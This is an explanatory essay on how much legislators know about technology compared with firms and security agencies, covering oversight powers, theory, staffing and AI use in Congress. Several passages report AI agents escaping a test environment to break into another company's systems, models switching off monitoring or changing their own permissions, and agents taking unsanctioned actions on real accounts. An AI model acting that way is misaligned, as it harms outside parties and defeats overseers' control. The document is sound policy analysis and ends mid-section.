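# The Knowledge Gap in Technology Policy: Legislators, Technology Firms and Security Services

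## What is the knowledge gap, and between whom?

Legislators write and approve the laws on new technologies, and they oversee the government agencies that use them. They usually know less about a technology than the company that builds it or the agency that deploys it, and this difference is the knowledge gap. It showed in disputes over encrypted phones in the 2010s, and in 2026 it is clearest in frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

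In July 2026 OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, disclosed that AI models it was testing had escaped a closed test environment, reached the internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Andy Ogles and Delia Ramirez, the chairman and senior minority member of a House of Representatives subcommittee on cybersecurity, wrote to OpenAI on 31 July to express doubts about how rigorously it secures and monitors its test environments and to ask for a briefing. All six footnotes in their letter cite OpenAI's statements or press reports, because the subcommittee had no other evidence to cite (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026).

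Ten days later, 29 House members put 23 numbered questions to OpenAI in a letter that the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026) published. They also asked the company to release the logs, the machine records of what the models had done. In question 13 they asked how many times in the past year a model in use inside the company had acted outside its authorised boundary, for instance by switching off monitoring or changing its own permissions, a number only OpenAI could know. The company replied on 31 August, a week after the members' deadline. It described work on automatic shutdown but did not provide the logs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026). It also pointed to its own technical accounts and to assessments by two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research. In a second letter, Casar (2026) called this insufficient,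 objecting that the investigators had six days of supervised access and could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI had still not given the number requested in question 13, and Anthropic, a rival AI developer that had received similar questions, released no logs and gave no number either, according to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar.

### Who knows what, and who may keep it back

The gap is between legislators and those who build or use the technology, namely technology firms and the executive branch, especially its security services. Firms know first-hand how they built a system, what it did in testing and what went wrong. Agencies know what they have bought, what they use it for and how well it works in the field. Legislators know first-hand what their constituents complain about and what a bill must contain to pass, but little of this knowledge helps them judge whether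 a technical claim is true.

Political scientists and economists use a broader term, information asymmetry, for any situation in which one party to a decision knows relevant facts that another does not. Some laws create these asymmetries by design, allowing firms to guard their methods as trade secrets and governments to classify information whose release would harm national security.

In the United States these protections are weaker against Congress than against the public. The Freedom of Information Act, under which anyone may request government records, exempts trade secrets, but agencies may not use that exemption to withhold them from Congress, as the law firm Covington (2022) pointed out. Committees can also issue subpoenas, which are legally binding demands for documents or testimony, to agencies and private firms. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight and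 Investigations* (2024) states that members other than committee chairs may not open an official investigation, call an official hearing or issue a subpoena, though they may ask for voluntary cooperation. (The Service is a support agency, a non-partisan body inside the legislative branch that does research for legislators.) In *Federal Trade Commission v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corporation*, a case about trade secrets held by a federal regulator, a US court made the same distinction between a formal request from Congress and the interest of a single member. So the 29 signatories of the August letter had no more power to compel an answer than a single member would have.

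Which classified material congressional staff may handle can depend on which office employs them, what security clearance they hold and whether they have signed a nondisclosure agreement, according to a tip sheet for staff from POGO, a government watchdog group. The president can also assert executive privilege, a claim to keep presidential deliberations confidential. The Congressional Research Service notes that an adequate showing of need can overcome the privilege. But Congress has to know roughly what information it is looking for before it can show that need.

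These rules matter because of oversight, a legislature's monitoring and questioning of how the executive uses its powers and money. The US Constitution does not mention oversight, but the Supreme Court has treated it as implied by the power to legislate, reasoning that without information Congress "would be shooting in the dark".

### Expertise and access

A legislator may be unable to judge a technical claim for two reasons. They may lack access, meaning the legal and practical ability to obtain information that a firm or agency holds. They may also lack the expertise to interpret and question technical information once they have it.

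In one case involving the FBI, the US federal police and domestic security service, the knowledge gap came almost entirely from a lack of access to information. The bureau's director, Chris Wray, repeatedly said in speeches that encryption had kept investigators out of nearly 7,800 phones and other devices in a single year. The FBI also gave the figure, 7,775, in sworn testimony to Congress, according to *FBI Admits its Claims of “Going Dark” Were Overblown* (2018), a press release from New America, a think tank that opposed the bureau's push for weaker encryption. In May 2018 officials conceded that the number was wrong. A programming error had led the bureau to over-count devices across three databases. *FBI overstated encryption problem with cell phones* (2018) relays a Washington Post estimate that the true figure was probably between 1,000 and 2,000. Nobody need have lied for the wrong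 figure to reach Congress. Expertise in cryptography would not have helped a legislator catch the mistake, because the FBI held both the devices and the databases and no one outside could redo the count.

A lack of expertise is evident in Congress. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft law on frontier AI that runs to nearly 270 pages. Anyone can read the draft, but judging whether its rules would work takes expertise, and the staff who must advise on such texts often start with very little. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that trains congressional staff, says many of them tell him "my boss wants to do something on AI", with no further direction. Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*, which reports the remark, says staff need enough technical literacy "to know which questions to ask, which answers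 to distrust".

Lack of access and lack of expertise need different remedies. A duty to disclose can provide access but not expertise, while a new technical adviser can provide expertise but may still have no right to see a firm's logs. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that describing a problem as information asymmetry assumes the less informed party could understand the facts if given them. It argues that this assumption weakens as AI systems grow more capable, and the obstacle shifts from company secrecy to overseers' limited capacity, which disclosure "alone does not reach".

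The Hugging Face incident gives some support to this. According to Casar's second letter, roughly 1,200 AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) coordinated with one another. The outside investigators used AI to help analyse the agents' actions and warned that they could not rule out errors in that analysis. If OpenAI had published every log, a congressional office would have faced the same mass of material with fewer specialists. Still, access was the first obstacle here. Whoever drafted the 23 detailed questions knew what to ask for. Lack of expertise can also limit access, because it takes some expertise to request the right record.

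Expertise and access to information both depend on legislative capacity, meaning the staff, skills, time, money and legal powers a legislature has for its work. A legislature can gain expertise with money and time, but its access depends more on its legal powers and its will to use them.

The term knowledge gap does not cover ignorance that legislators share with the companies and agencies they oversee. The last of the 23 questions was what OpenAI itself still did not know about the incident. Just Security's *The Double Black Box* describes a similar problem in national security, where agencies have begun to use AI systems that their own users cannot inspect. Congress cannot see the decisions because they are classified, and the officials who make them cannot see part of the reasoning because the AI is opaque. Even if an agency disclosed everything it had, its overseers would understand about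 as little as it does, so only research or testing would help.

### The chain of delegation

Political scientists often analyse the knowledge gap in terms of a principal and an agent. The principal hands a task to the agent, who usually knows more about it and may have different aims. For example, a house owner who hires a builder may pick a bad one, because competence is hard to judge in advance (adverse selection), or a good one who does poor work where the owner can't see it (moral hazard).

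Strøm (2000), in *Delegation and Accountability in Parliamentary Democracies*, applied this theory to parliamentary government. Voters delegate to legislators, who delegate to an executive, and each body is accountable to the one that delegated to it. Some knowledge is lost at each step, and modern technology adds another step because the executive depends on private firms for the systems it uses and for much of what it knows about them.

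Voters see only the public part of what their representatives do. When a committee hears classified evidence, its members may learn that a programme works badly and be unable to tell the people who elected them. Voters then have to judge how well those members oversaw the programme without knowing how it worked.

The gap between legislators and the executive is larger, or at least better described. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) calls the information asymmetry between agencies and their legislative overseers "vast". Committee staff spread their time over many subjects and cannot match specialists who have spent years on one. Agencies also mostly control the production of the records on which oversight relies, so their choices about what to write down and hand over shape what a committee can find. The paper also cautions that ignorance does not explain all bad oversight. Some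 legislators do not want to oversee, because it is politically costly or because they would rather blame the agency afterwards, and more information will not change their minds.

The executive in turn often knows less than its suppliers. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites a warning of "a severe shortage of federal staff with AI expertise" and links the shortage to pay that cannot compete with industry's. Regulators can turn to firms for the missing expertise, but the firms' advice also reflects their own interests. Firms also keep some information secret. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026) reports interviews with companies that sell AI to American public bodies, and with officials on the buying side, about a form on which vendors describe their products. Participants regarded details such as how a vendor instructs or fine-tunes its model as competitive assets. Many vendors could not have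 fully completed the form even if they had wanted to, because they had built their products on another company's model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, and could not inspect it.

So a legislator who asks an agency about an AI tool may get the agency's version of what a vendor said about a model that the vendor cannot examine. Even the original developer does not have full knowledge. For example, Hugging Face had detected the July intrusion and begun to investigate before OpenAI contacted it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment that more than 30 countries and international organisations helped to guide, lists limited visibility into how AI risks are "identified, evaluated, and managed in practice" among the difficulties that policymakers face.

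If these losses grow large enough, they amount to a democratic deficit, meaning that citizens have too little control over public decisions through their elected representatives. A knowledge gap alone does not prove such a deficit, because people can often rely safely on things they do not understand, as most homeowners do with their wiring. The deficit begins when legislators can no longer tell good conduct from bad, or can tell but have no means to act on it.

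### Presidential and parliamentary systems

The gap depends on who drafts the laws. In a presidential system such as the American one, voters elect the legislature and the head of the executive separately, and Congress writes the laws itself. In a parliamentary system such as the British one, the government is formed from the parliamentary majority and needs its support to stay in office. Ministers and their civil servants draft most important bills, which parliament then debates, amends and votes on. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Transformer that civil servants do more of the policy development in parliamentary systems, while members of Congress and their staff have to write rules for technologies that few of them know well.

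In Congress, a lack of expertise causes harm early, when someone has to decide what a bill should require. Briefings from AI companies provide some of the missing expertise. Until 1995, Congress had its own technical advisory office, the Office of Technology Assessment, to help with this work.

Congress's power to get information looks strong because it can issue subpoenas and its members are elected separately from the president, but in practice the majority party controls that power. Stanciuc (2026), in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*, noted that the Democrats who wanted AI executives to testify under oath could not convene the hearing themselves. That decision lay with the Republican Speaker and committee chairs. A minority-party member of a committee has a limited right to call witnesses and, in the House, up to five minutes to question each one.

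Members of a parliament need less expertise for drafting, since others do it for them, but they need it to find the weak point in a text that a department has spent months preparing. The access problem also arises within parliament itself, because most of the members whose votes could force a minister to answer belong to the minister's own party. Strøm argued that parliamentary government may be particularly suited to dealing with adverse selection but is less certain to prevent moral hazard. He counted ineffective accountability and a lack of transparency among its disadvantages. These weaknesses are a problem for technology policy because much of what a legislature needs to know concerns what an agency or its supplier did after the vote.

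Britain has narrowed the knowledge gap for its executive but not for its legislators. It has exempted its AI Security Institute, a body within the executive that tests frontier models, from the usual civil service pay limits so that the institute can recruit specialists whom companies would otherwise hire. In August 2026 the institute revealed that, during its own cybersecurity tests, agents running on an OpenAI model had taken two unsanctioned actions involving real external accounts and services. The American House members used that finding in their letter. But the institute's specialists work for ministers, so a British MP who wants to question its results, or the government's use of them, has no more technical help than before.

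## How much must a legislator understand?

Every legislator votes on things they do not fully understand. A member of Congress may deal with drug approvals, aircraft safety and encryption in the same month, and nobody could master all three. People disagree about how much judgment legislators can leave to others, and to whom.

### Weber and the power of inquiry

In *Parlament und Regierung im neugeordneten Deutschland* (*Parliament and Government in a Reconstructed Germany*), the German sociologist Max Weber (1918) asked how a parliament could control a state run by trained, salaried officials. Such officials decide the matters that affect people's daily needs, and Weber thought this was as true of a large democracy as of a monarchy.

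Weber traced the officials' power to two kinds of knowledge. The first is technical training, which a parliament can match by finding trained people of its own. The second is the facts that officials collect in their work and keep in files that nobody else sees. They can escape control altogether by declaring those facts an official secret, and Weber regarded this secrecy as their most important instrument of power. His distinction is close to the one between expertise and access.

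The imperial constitution gave the Reichstag, the German parliament, no right to hold inquiries, so even its ablest members remained amateurs. Weber wanted committees that could question experts under oath with officials from the relevant department present. He expected them to use this power rarely, because the threat alone would make ministers answer ordinary questions properly. He also wanted a minority of members to be able to start an inquiry, so that the governing majority could not block it.

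On this view, legislators don't need to start as specialists. They learn a subject by working on it in committee, where they can demand papers and check one witness's testimony against another's. The House members who wrote to OpenAI in August 2026 asked informed questions but lacked these powers. Weber was writing about officials, but his argument applies equally to a company that alone holds its models' logs. The argument assumes that a committee can find experts who don't depend on the body it is investigating, which is harder when companies employ so many of them.

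### Dahl's case against rule by experts

One response to the knowledge gap is to let specialists make the decisions. Political theorists call this guardianship, after the guardians, the trained ruling class in Plato's *Republic*. Robert Dahl, a political scientist at Yale, took the idea seriously but argued against it in his 1985 book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons*. He had written in 1953 that "the political processes of democracy do not operate effectively" on atomic energy policy, in an essay quoted by Arms Control Wonk (2016). In *Las armas nucleares*, a lecture drawn from the book, Dahl (1985) explained that he chose nuclear weapons as the test because few policies are so complex and none has such large consequences. If guardianship is right anywhere, he reasoned, it should be right there.

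Dahl's main point was that technical knowledge does not settle moral choices. Someone has to decide whether a country may threaten a massacre to prevent one, whether it should destroy enemy cities after losing its own, and when surrender would be better than fighting on. Knowing how missiles work does not qualify anyone to make these decisions, and Dahl suspected that technical work might even dull a person's moral sense.

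He also doubted the specialists' practical judgement. The United States had fitted its missiles with several warheads, each aimed at a different target. The Soviet Union did the same, arms control became harder, and by 1985 the Pentagon was suggesting that both sides go back to missiles with single warheads. Many critics had used common sense to predict these problems.

Dahl's third argument concerns risk, and he illustrated it with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In the experiment's scenario, a new strain of flu will kill 600 people unless the government acts. One programme will save 200 of them for certain. The other has a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Both save 200 people on average. Most people prefer the first programme, but when the experimenters describe the same options in terms of deaths, most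 prefer the second. Sophisticated respondents switch as often as naive ones.

In real policy the probabilities are usually unknown too. Dahl imagined a choice between two defence strategies. Under one, war is fairly unlikely but would kill almost everyone in the country. Under the other, war is more likely but would kill about a quarter of the population. If the second strategy makes war four times as likely, expected deaths are roughly equal, and people could still reasonably disagree about which to choose. Specialists can try to estimate the odds, but they have no special authority on which gamble a country should take. (Legislators are presumably just as inconsistent as everyone else in the flu experiment, so that part of the argument takes away the experts' advantage without giving one to politicians.)

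Shaveko disputes Dahl's premises in *The democracy and substantive justice*, arguing that governing takes virtues and competences that some people inevitably have more of than others. That may well be true, but somebody would still have to identify those people and remove the ones who turn out badly, and Dahl noted that no authoritarian regime had found a satisfactory way of doing either. He did not object to delegating authority to experts, because voters can take it back, whereas under guardianship they could recover it only by revolution.

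One of Dahl's examples shows the limits of his conclusion. The "football" is the briefcase with the coded messages a US president would use to order a nuclear strike. The official in charge of it from the Johnson to the Carter administration wrote that no new president received more than one memo on its contents, and that no president could open it. Those presidents had the authority to order a strike but hardly knew their options. Dahl gives good reasons for elected officials to keep the decision, but they also need to know enough to make it.

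### Can legislators set the aims and leave the means to experts?

A common answer is a division of labour. *The Democratization of Science* describes the standard version, in which the public sets goals through the democratic process, and scientists explain how to reach them and what each option would lead to. A legislator could then decide how much privacy to give up for easier criminal investigations, and leave the cryptography to cryptographers. Scientific bodies such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments, still describe their work roughly this way.

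The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk argues that the line between aims and means cannot be maintained. Her book *Politics and Expertise* (2021) traces the idea of such a line to Weber. *Judging the Science*, a review of the book in *Issues in Science and Technology*, agrees that the real division is "not nearly as clean as its adherents imagine". Pamuk's journal article *COVID-19 and the Paradox of Scientific Advice* (2021) shows where values enter. Evidence is never complete, so an adviser has to judge whether it is sufficient, and that judgment depends on what the evidence is for and how bad each kind of mistake would be.

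Suppose a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of L. On average, it is worth taking if the probability of the loss is greater than C/L. If the loss would be a hundred times the cost, the threshold is 1 per cent. An adviser who leaves out every risk below 5 per cent to keep the report short and well supported has then rejected some worthwhile precautions before any politician sees them. Pamuk finds similar judgements in the choice of what to summarise and in words such as "damage" and "risk", which both describe a change and imply that it is bad. Advisers could avoid such judgements by reporting only the best-supported findings, but their advice would then be less useful.

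In Britain's early response to COVID-19, for example, the government's main scientific advisory group recommended no strict measures until late March 2020. Members later told interviewers that they had not seriously considered a lockdown, partly because they believed it would be politically unacceptable. Judging what the public would put up with is a politician's job, but the scientists made that judgement themselves, without presenting it as a choice.

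In the American swine flu scare of 1976, the experts' uncertainty was lost before their advice reached the president. An advisory committee first recommended producing a vaccine but not giving it to people. The director of the Centers for Disease Control, the federal public health agency, then telephoned the members to ask whether they would oppose immunising every citizen. None did, and President Gerald Ford accepted the plan. By the end of the year 40 million Americans had received a vaccine that raised the risk of a rare nerve disease, and the pandemic never came. Ford would have learned more from hearing how unsure the committee was than from hearing that nobody objected.

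Values also shape the research that advisers draw on. Pamuk (2022), in a summary of the book *Politics and expertise*, points out that influential early COVID-19 models counted deaths but left out the economic and social effects of the policies. A politician who wanted to weigh those effects had little evidence about them.

Pamuk would keep the experts but expose their disagreements. According to Oxford Political Review's *Zeynep Pamuk on Politics and Expertise* (2024), she would let advisory committees publish minority opinions, and would set up a "science court" in which a jury of citizens gives non-binding advice. The economists Tim Besley and Andrés Velasco take a similar view in *Politicians can't hide behind scientists forever*, arguing that it is as dangerous for politicians to outsource judgement to experts as to ignore them, especially when the advice is contested.

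The division of labour between legislators and advisers is still useful, because some questions are factual. How many phones the FBI could not unlock, for example, does not depend on one's view of encryption. But legislators need to be able to recognise where an adviser has already made a choice for them.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

Perhaps legislators could know much less and wait for people to complain. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) set out the standard version of this idea. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress examines a sample of agency activity for violations of its goals. In "fire alarm" oversight, it sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine agency decisions, bring charges and seek remedies. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) gives annual budget hearings as an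 example of a patrol. Its example of a fire alarm is the 2014 reports by news outlets and an inspector general of long waits for care at veterans' hospitals, to which Congress responded with investigations and a new law.

Fire-alarm oversight requires legislators to learn much less, because the people who complain already know the details. It also suits politicians' incentives. Brookings' *Congressional Oversight* (2016) cites the political scientist Morris Fiorina's observation that oversight takes time and effort and brings members little electoral reward, and adds that the fire-alarm kind at least "grabs headlines". But members also act without waiting for complaints. *Keeping tabs on the executive* (Selin, 2023) found that Congress oversees the executive much more often, and in more ways, than scholars had assumed.

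The system depends on who can raise the alarm. Cameron and Gordon (2021), in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, call these people sentinels and describe several ways they can mislead. An agency's clients, for example, complain when it wrongly refuses a benefit but not when it wrongly grants one. A sentinel with extreme views may raise the alarm so often that nobody listens. Cameron and Gordon add that in elections, an alarm from a challenger helps voters only if they can check it with almost no effort, because otherwise the accused can call it fake.

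New technology adds a more basic problem, because people may not know it has affected them. Someone ranked low by a hidden scoring system sees only a refusal. The July 2026 incident had an outside victim, Hugging Face, which noticed the intrusion itself. When a model switches off monitoring inside the company that built it, there may be no outside victim, and the staff who notice may have signed agreements not to talk. In intelligence work, secrecy laws can stop nearly everyone who knows from speaking about it.

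In such cases a legislator can learn very little from silence. Somebody has to go and look, and a patrol takes more expertise than a fire alarm, because the inspectors have to know which records to pull and what a normal one looks like.

### Must a regulator be a user?

In 2026 members of Congress began to argue about whether they needed personal experience of AI to regulate it. *An aging Congress attempts to regulate AI without using it* (Otterbein, Solender and Kight, 2026) reported that many members and governors seldom or never use AI. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said in a statement that you "don't need to do drugs like heroin to know they should be regulated". Senator Tim Kaine said he had read a lot about AI and trusted his own judgement more than AI's.

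Other members disagree. Senator John Hickenlooper, who uses AI "for everything", was astonished that any senator does not. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, said that experience with AI helps when writing laws about it. An anonymous House Democrat thought that anyone overseeing AI must use it regularly. Rob Flaherty, a Democratic strategist, said that understanding what AI can do is "essential" to deciding what to do about it.

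Pallone is right that one can decide whether to regulate something without trying it, but deciding how to regulate it is harder. Legislators rely on doctors and chemists for the details of drug laws, and heroin, unlike AI, does not gain new abilities every few months. Kaine's own experience also suggests that first-hand use matters. The only AI use he was familiar with was a tool that tries to summarise his email chains and often gets them wrong. One weak product is a poor guide to agents that can break into another company's systems. Spending an afternoon giving a current model real work would correct that impression more easily than a briefing could.

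But using a released product shows a legislator only what it does for one person, not what it does to people who never chose to use it or what a company's unreleased models do in testing. Using ChatGPT would not tell Hickenlooper the answer to question 13 in the House members' letter. So a legislator who writes AI law should try the technology, or at least watch a staff member use it on something they both understand, but it would be a mistake to treat regular use as a qualification for oversight.

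### Deferring too much

Some critics worry more about legislators who are too impressed by technical people. Mittelsteadt (2023), in *The Crisis of Technical Deference in AI Policy*, complained that American officials kept handing AI policy to technologists. By his count, only four of the 26 members of a White House advisory committee on AI had a non-technical background. He quoted Representative Ted Lieu's view that legislators "lack the necessary knowledge to set laws and guidelines" and should rely on an expert agency.

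Mittelsteadt's best example is a task force on whether the government should provide shared computing power for AI researchers. Congress required its 12 leaders to be technical experts, yet the main reason for the project was economic: a fear that the cost of computing kept all but the largest companies out of the field. The task force's 104-page report included detailed plans for running the service but only two paragraphs on the nature of the problem. Mittelsteadt thought that computing costs were usually not a substantial barrier. The economics of AI have changed greatly since then, so he may no longer be right, but the task force should have examined the question before designing the service.

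Mittelsteadt is a computer scientist, and he accepts that the government needs more technical staff. His complaint is compatible with the worry about legislators' ignorance, because those who cannot question an expert can only ignore the advice or follow it. Following it is usually easier when the subject is unfamiliar.

### A workable standard

A reasonable minimum is that legislators can ask a small number of questions, recognise when a witness has not answered them, and know which parts of an answer they can leave to someone else to judge. The questions need little technical knowledge:

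- What are we trying to achieve, and who pays if it goes wrong? An adviser can describe the consequences, but the choice belongs to the legislator.
- How do you know, and who outside your organisation could check? If members had asked the FBI how it counted its locked phones, and had the records to go with the answer, a statistician could have looked for double counting.
- How likely is it, and which possibilities did you leave out? Advisers can judge whether an estimate is sound. Legislators have to decide how much risk is acceptable, and they need to hear about options that the experts dropped as politically impossible.
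- Which competent people disagree with you, and is the disagreement about facts or about what matters?
- If this failed, who would notice, and would they be free to tell us? If the answer is nobody, the law needs to provide for inspections.

Legislators can leave much of the rest to a trusted adviser, such as judging whether a test measures what a company claims, whether engineers could comply with a draft rule, or whether a technical excuse for withholding something is plausible. The adviser should be independent of the firm or agency involved and come from the right field. The computing task force, for example, would have needed an economist as well as a computer scientist. Legislators can check their own understanding by trying to explain what would happen if the adviser were wrong.

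Question 13, on how often OpenAI's models had overstepped their authorised boundaries, meets this standard. A legislator can ask it without knowing how a model works, but would need an adviser to judge the reply, because a company could keep the number low by defining the boundaries loosely.

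## How large is the gap, and why does it persist?

Nobody appears to have tested the members of a national legislature on their knowledge of a technology, so estimates of the gap rest on indirect evidence. Journalists have asked members whether they use AI, pollsters have asked them how well they think they understand it, and researchers have counted the staff who could advise them on it.

### Who uses AI?

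More than two dozen members of Congress and governors told Otterbein and colleagues in September 2026 that they did not use AI or had rarely used it. Roger Wicker, who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, answered "Heavens no", and James Risch, who chairs the Foreign Relations Committee, does not use it either. Rosa DeLauro, the senior Democrat on the House Appropriations Committee, said she needed a "primer on AI".

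Two dozen people are about 4 per cent of the 535 voting members of Congress and 50 state governors. Because these interviews were not a random sample, the true share of non-users could be close to that or many times higher. It is also unclear what the politicians counted as use. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse didn't think he used AI, then mentioned that a Google search "kicks off an AI thing".

The Washington Post's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026), published a month earlier and also based on a couple of dozen interviews, gave nearly the opposite impression. Senator Tommy Tuberville talks to ChatGPT about Medicare on long drives. One subcommittee used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing and help write the members' questions. Both accounts can be true, because staff do most of the work in congressional offices. Representative Cleo Fields does not use AI,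 but it saves his press secretary three or four hours a week.

Purchasing records avoid the problem of whom to interview, but they miss a lot of AI use. The House bought 6,000 licences for Microsoft's Copilot in 2025, and about half are in use, enough for roughly a third of House staff. Others use ChatGPT or Claude, sometimes through personal accounts. NOTUS's *Lawmakers Find a New Legislative Assistant* identified 19 House members' offices that had paid for ChatGPT Pro, a count that excludes users of the free version.

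Age is an imperfect guide to how well members of Congress know technology. NOTUS, which puts the median age in the Senate at 64.7, reports that younger members are often quicker to take up new technology and know more about it. But Representative Bobby Scott, 79, uses AI every day, while House Speaker Mike Johnson, 54, said in late 2025 that he didn't think he had ever used it.

None of this measures understanding. In the summer of 2026 an aide to Representative Anna Paulina Luna pasted a chatbot's answer, including its time stamp, into the public summary of an amendment to the annual defence bill, yet any survey of AI use would count the office as a user.

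### What the Senate allows

Senate rules also restrict what staff can learn about AI at work. In March 2026 the office of the Sergeant at Arms, which runs the chamber's computer systems, approved Copilot, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. The House also allows Anthropic's Claude chatbot. Each Senate employee can have one free licence, for either ChatGPT or Gemini, FedScoop reported. But McDaniel (2026) reports in *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off from its most advanced tools* that Senate offices may not use the more advanced tools at the centre of the debate over AI safety. Chen (2026) explains in *Senate AI Tools Approved With Agentic Systems Banned* that the policy bars tools that can reach Senate drives, email or chats on their own. That rules out agents such as Claude Code.

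The ban makes sense for security, because an agent that can read a senator's email can also leak it, and the July incident at OpenAI showed that agents sometimes go beyond their instructions. But the ban also means that people who draft rules for agents may never have seen one work. Staff could avoid most of the risk by trying an agent on a separate computer with no Senate data on it.

The title of Here & Now's *Congress wants to regulate AI. But lawmakers can barely use it* (2026) overstates the problem, because the approved chatbots can do plenty of research and drafting. Practice may also differ from the written rules, since most of the staff who spoke to The Washington Post did not know their chamber's rules, and nobody could name a case in which either chamber had disciplined someone for breaking them.

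### What legislators say they understand

The best-known survey of legislators on AI dates from May 2023, when the polling company YouGov questioned 108 British MPs online. Only 23 per cent felt they understood what AI would mean for citizens and society, according to Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023). For a sample of that size from a house of 650, the margin of error is about seven points either way. The larger problem is that the question measures confidence rather than knowledge. An MP who has read a great deal about AI may feel less sure of its effects than one who has read a single article. The result is also dated, because ChatGPT was only six months old at the time and the 2024 general election has since replaced about half of the House of Commons.

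In a newer survey, Zambia's National Assembly questioned all its members and staff before planning AI training. The survey found uneven knowledge and "significant gaps in AI governance awareness", according to the Inter-Parliamentary Union, to which most national parliaments belong. Questioning everyone removes the sampling problem, but because the survey was meant to identify training needs, it was likely to find gaps.

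The same organisation polled participants at a conference on parliaments and AI in Kuala Lumpur in November 2025. IPU's *From vision to action* (2026) reports that none of them said their parliament had reached an advanced stage in using AI. People who travel to such a conference probably come from parliaments that are keener on AI, so the rest are unlikely to be further ahead.

In a 2016 survey cited by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, 81 per cent of senior congressional staff called access to high-quality, non-partisan expertise "very important", but only 24 per cent were "very satisfied" with what they had. The survey is ten years old and reports staff's opinions rather than measuring the gap itself, but these staff need the expertise for their work.

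### Fewer people to ask

Staff numbers provide a much longer record. *House of Representatives Staff Levels, 1977-2023* (Petersen 2023) and *Senate Staff Levels, 1977-2022* (Petersen and Wolanin 2023) use counts of names in each chamber's telephone directories, because neither chamber seems to publish an official count. *Science, Technology, and Democracy* (Graves and Schuman 2020) gives staff figures for two support agencies, the Congressional Research Service and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

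| Staff | 1985 | 1994 | 1996 | Latest in series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House committees | 1,997 | 1,947 | 1,306 | 1,170 (2023) |
| Senate committees | 1,137 | 1,094 | 929 | 1,194 (2022) |
| House members' offices | 6,737 | 7,284 | 6,532 | 6,680 (2023) |
| House leadership offices | 66 | 112 | 128 | 188 (2023) |
| GAO | – | 4,572 | 3,677 | 2,989 (2015) |
| Congressional Research Service | – | 835 | 729 | 609 (2015) |

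House committees, which do much of the detailed work on bills and oversight, lost 35 per cent of their staff between 1994 and 1995 and have never recovered. Senate committees also shrank, but by 2004 they had more staff than in 1994. So the common claim that Congress has lost its experts is mainly true of the House and the support agencies.

The House science committee, which deals most directly with technology, lost 45 per cent of its staff between 1994 and 2016, going from 92 to 51. House committees as a whole lost 33 per cent over the same period.

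Members' own offices kept their staff numbers but moved people to their districts, where staff mostly help constituents. The average House member had 9.4 staff in Washington in 1984 and 7.9 in 2004. Graves and Schuman emphasise this shift, but it had partly reversed by 2023, when the average was 8.4. Those who remain in Washington have far more mail to answer. Congress received about 106 million letters and emails in 2000 and 200 million in 2004.

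Telephone directories are a crude source because they can list people who have left and miss people who have just arrived. The figures for House members' offices until 2019 are also estimates from a sample of 45. Headcounts also don't measure skills. A committee could have fewer staff than in 1985 but more who can read a technical report. Graves and Schuman acknowledge that they do not know how many of the lost support agency staff were analysts.

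Congress has regained some of its capacity to assess technology. In 2019 GAO set up its Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics (STAA) team, which has grown from 49 people to more than 100, according to Transformer.

### Pay and departures

Professional staff members, the typical policy specialists on House committees, had median pay of $129,509 in 2025, measured in 2026 dollars, according to the Congressional Research Service. After inflation, that was 23 per cent less than in 2006, while the pay scale for civil servants in Washington fell only 2 per cent. Since 2016, however, median pay for the committee job has risen 14 per cent.

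These medians come from small groups because the Congressional Research Service includes at most two people with the same title from each committee, and only those who held the job all year. Another of its reports shows that median pay for professional staff members on Senate committees fell by 18 per cent in one year, to $111,404 in the 2024 financial year. That probably reflects a change in who held the jobs more than pay cuts.

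Members' offices pay less. The median legislative assistant in a House office earned $78,605 in 2024 and the median legislative director $120,715, both in 2025 dollars, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025).

AI companies compete for many of the same people with salaries and stock that Transformer says Congress "couldn't possibly match". A legal cap on pay rules out matching the highest offers. A House committee can pay no one more than $228,000 in 2026, 15 per cent less in real terms than the 2001 cap, and it has no stock to offer. The members who would have to raise the cap earn $174,000, and their pay has lost about a third of its real value since 2006.

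The House introduced a minimum staff salary of $45,000, and the share of congressional aides earning less than a living wage fell from 13 per cent in 2020 to 4.6 per cent in 2023, according to Roll Call's *Can knowledge be power?* (2026). Higher pay at the bottom helps offices keep receptionists but does little to attract machine learning engineers.

Many trained staff go into lobbying. LegiStorm (2026), a company that sells data on Congress, counted 755 former congressional employees who registered as lobbyists in 2025, over 45 per cent more than in 2024. Only about 100 lobbyists moved the other way. Timing explains part of the increase, because moves into lobbying usually slow down in a presidential election year and pick up afterwards, as LegiStorm notes elsewhere.

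Turnover among all staff is higher in the House than in the Senate. LegiStorm's turnover index, which gives more weight to the loss of highly paid staff, averaged 0.72 in House offices and 0.29 in Senate offices in 2025. Much of the 2025 turnover came from Republican staff who left to join the new administration. The Senate pays more, with a median salary of $80,215 compared with $70,882 in the House. Higher pay may help the Senate keep staff, but so may senators' six-year terms, and two chambers are too few to separate the causes.

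### Why Congress does not close the gap

Congress could change most of this if it wanted to. It sets its own budget and, as Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute told Transformer, can fund its support agencies at whatever level it likes. There are several common explanations for why it doesn't, and some fit the figures better than others.

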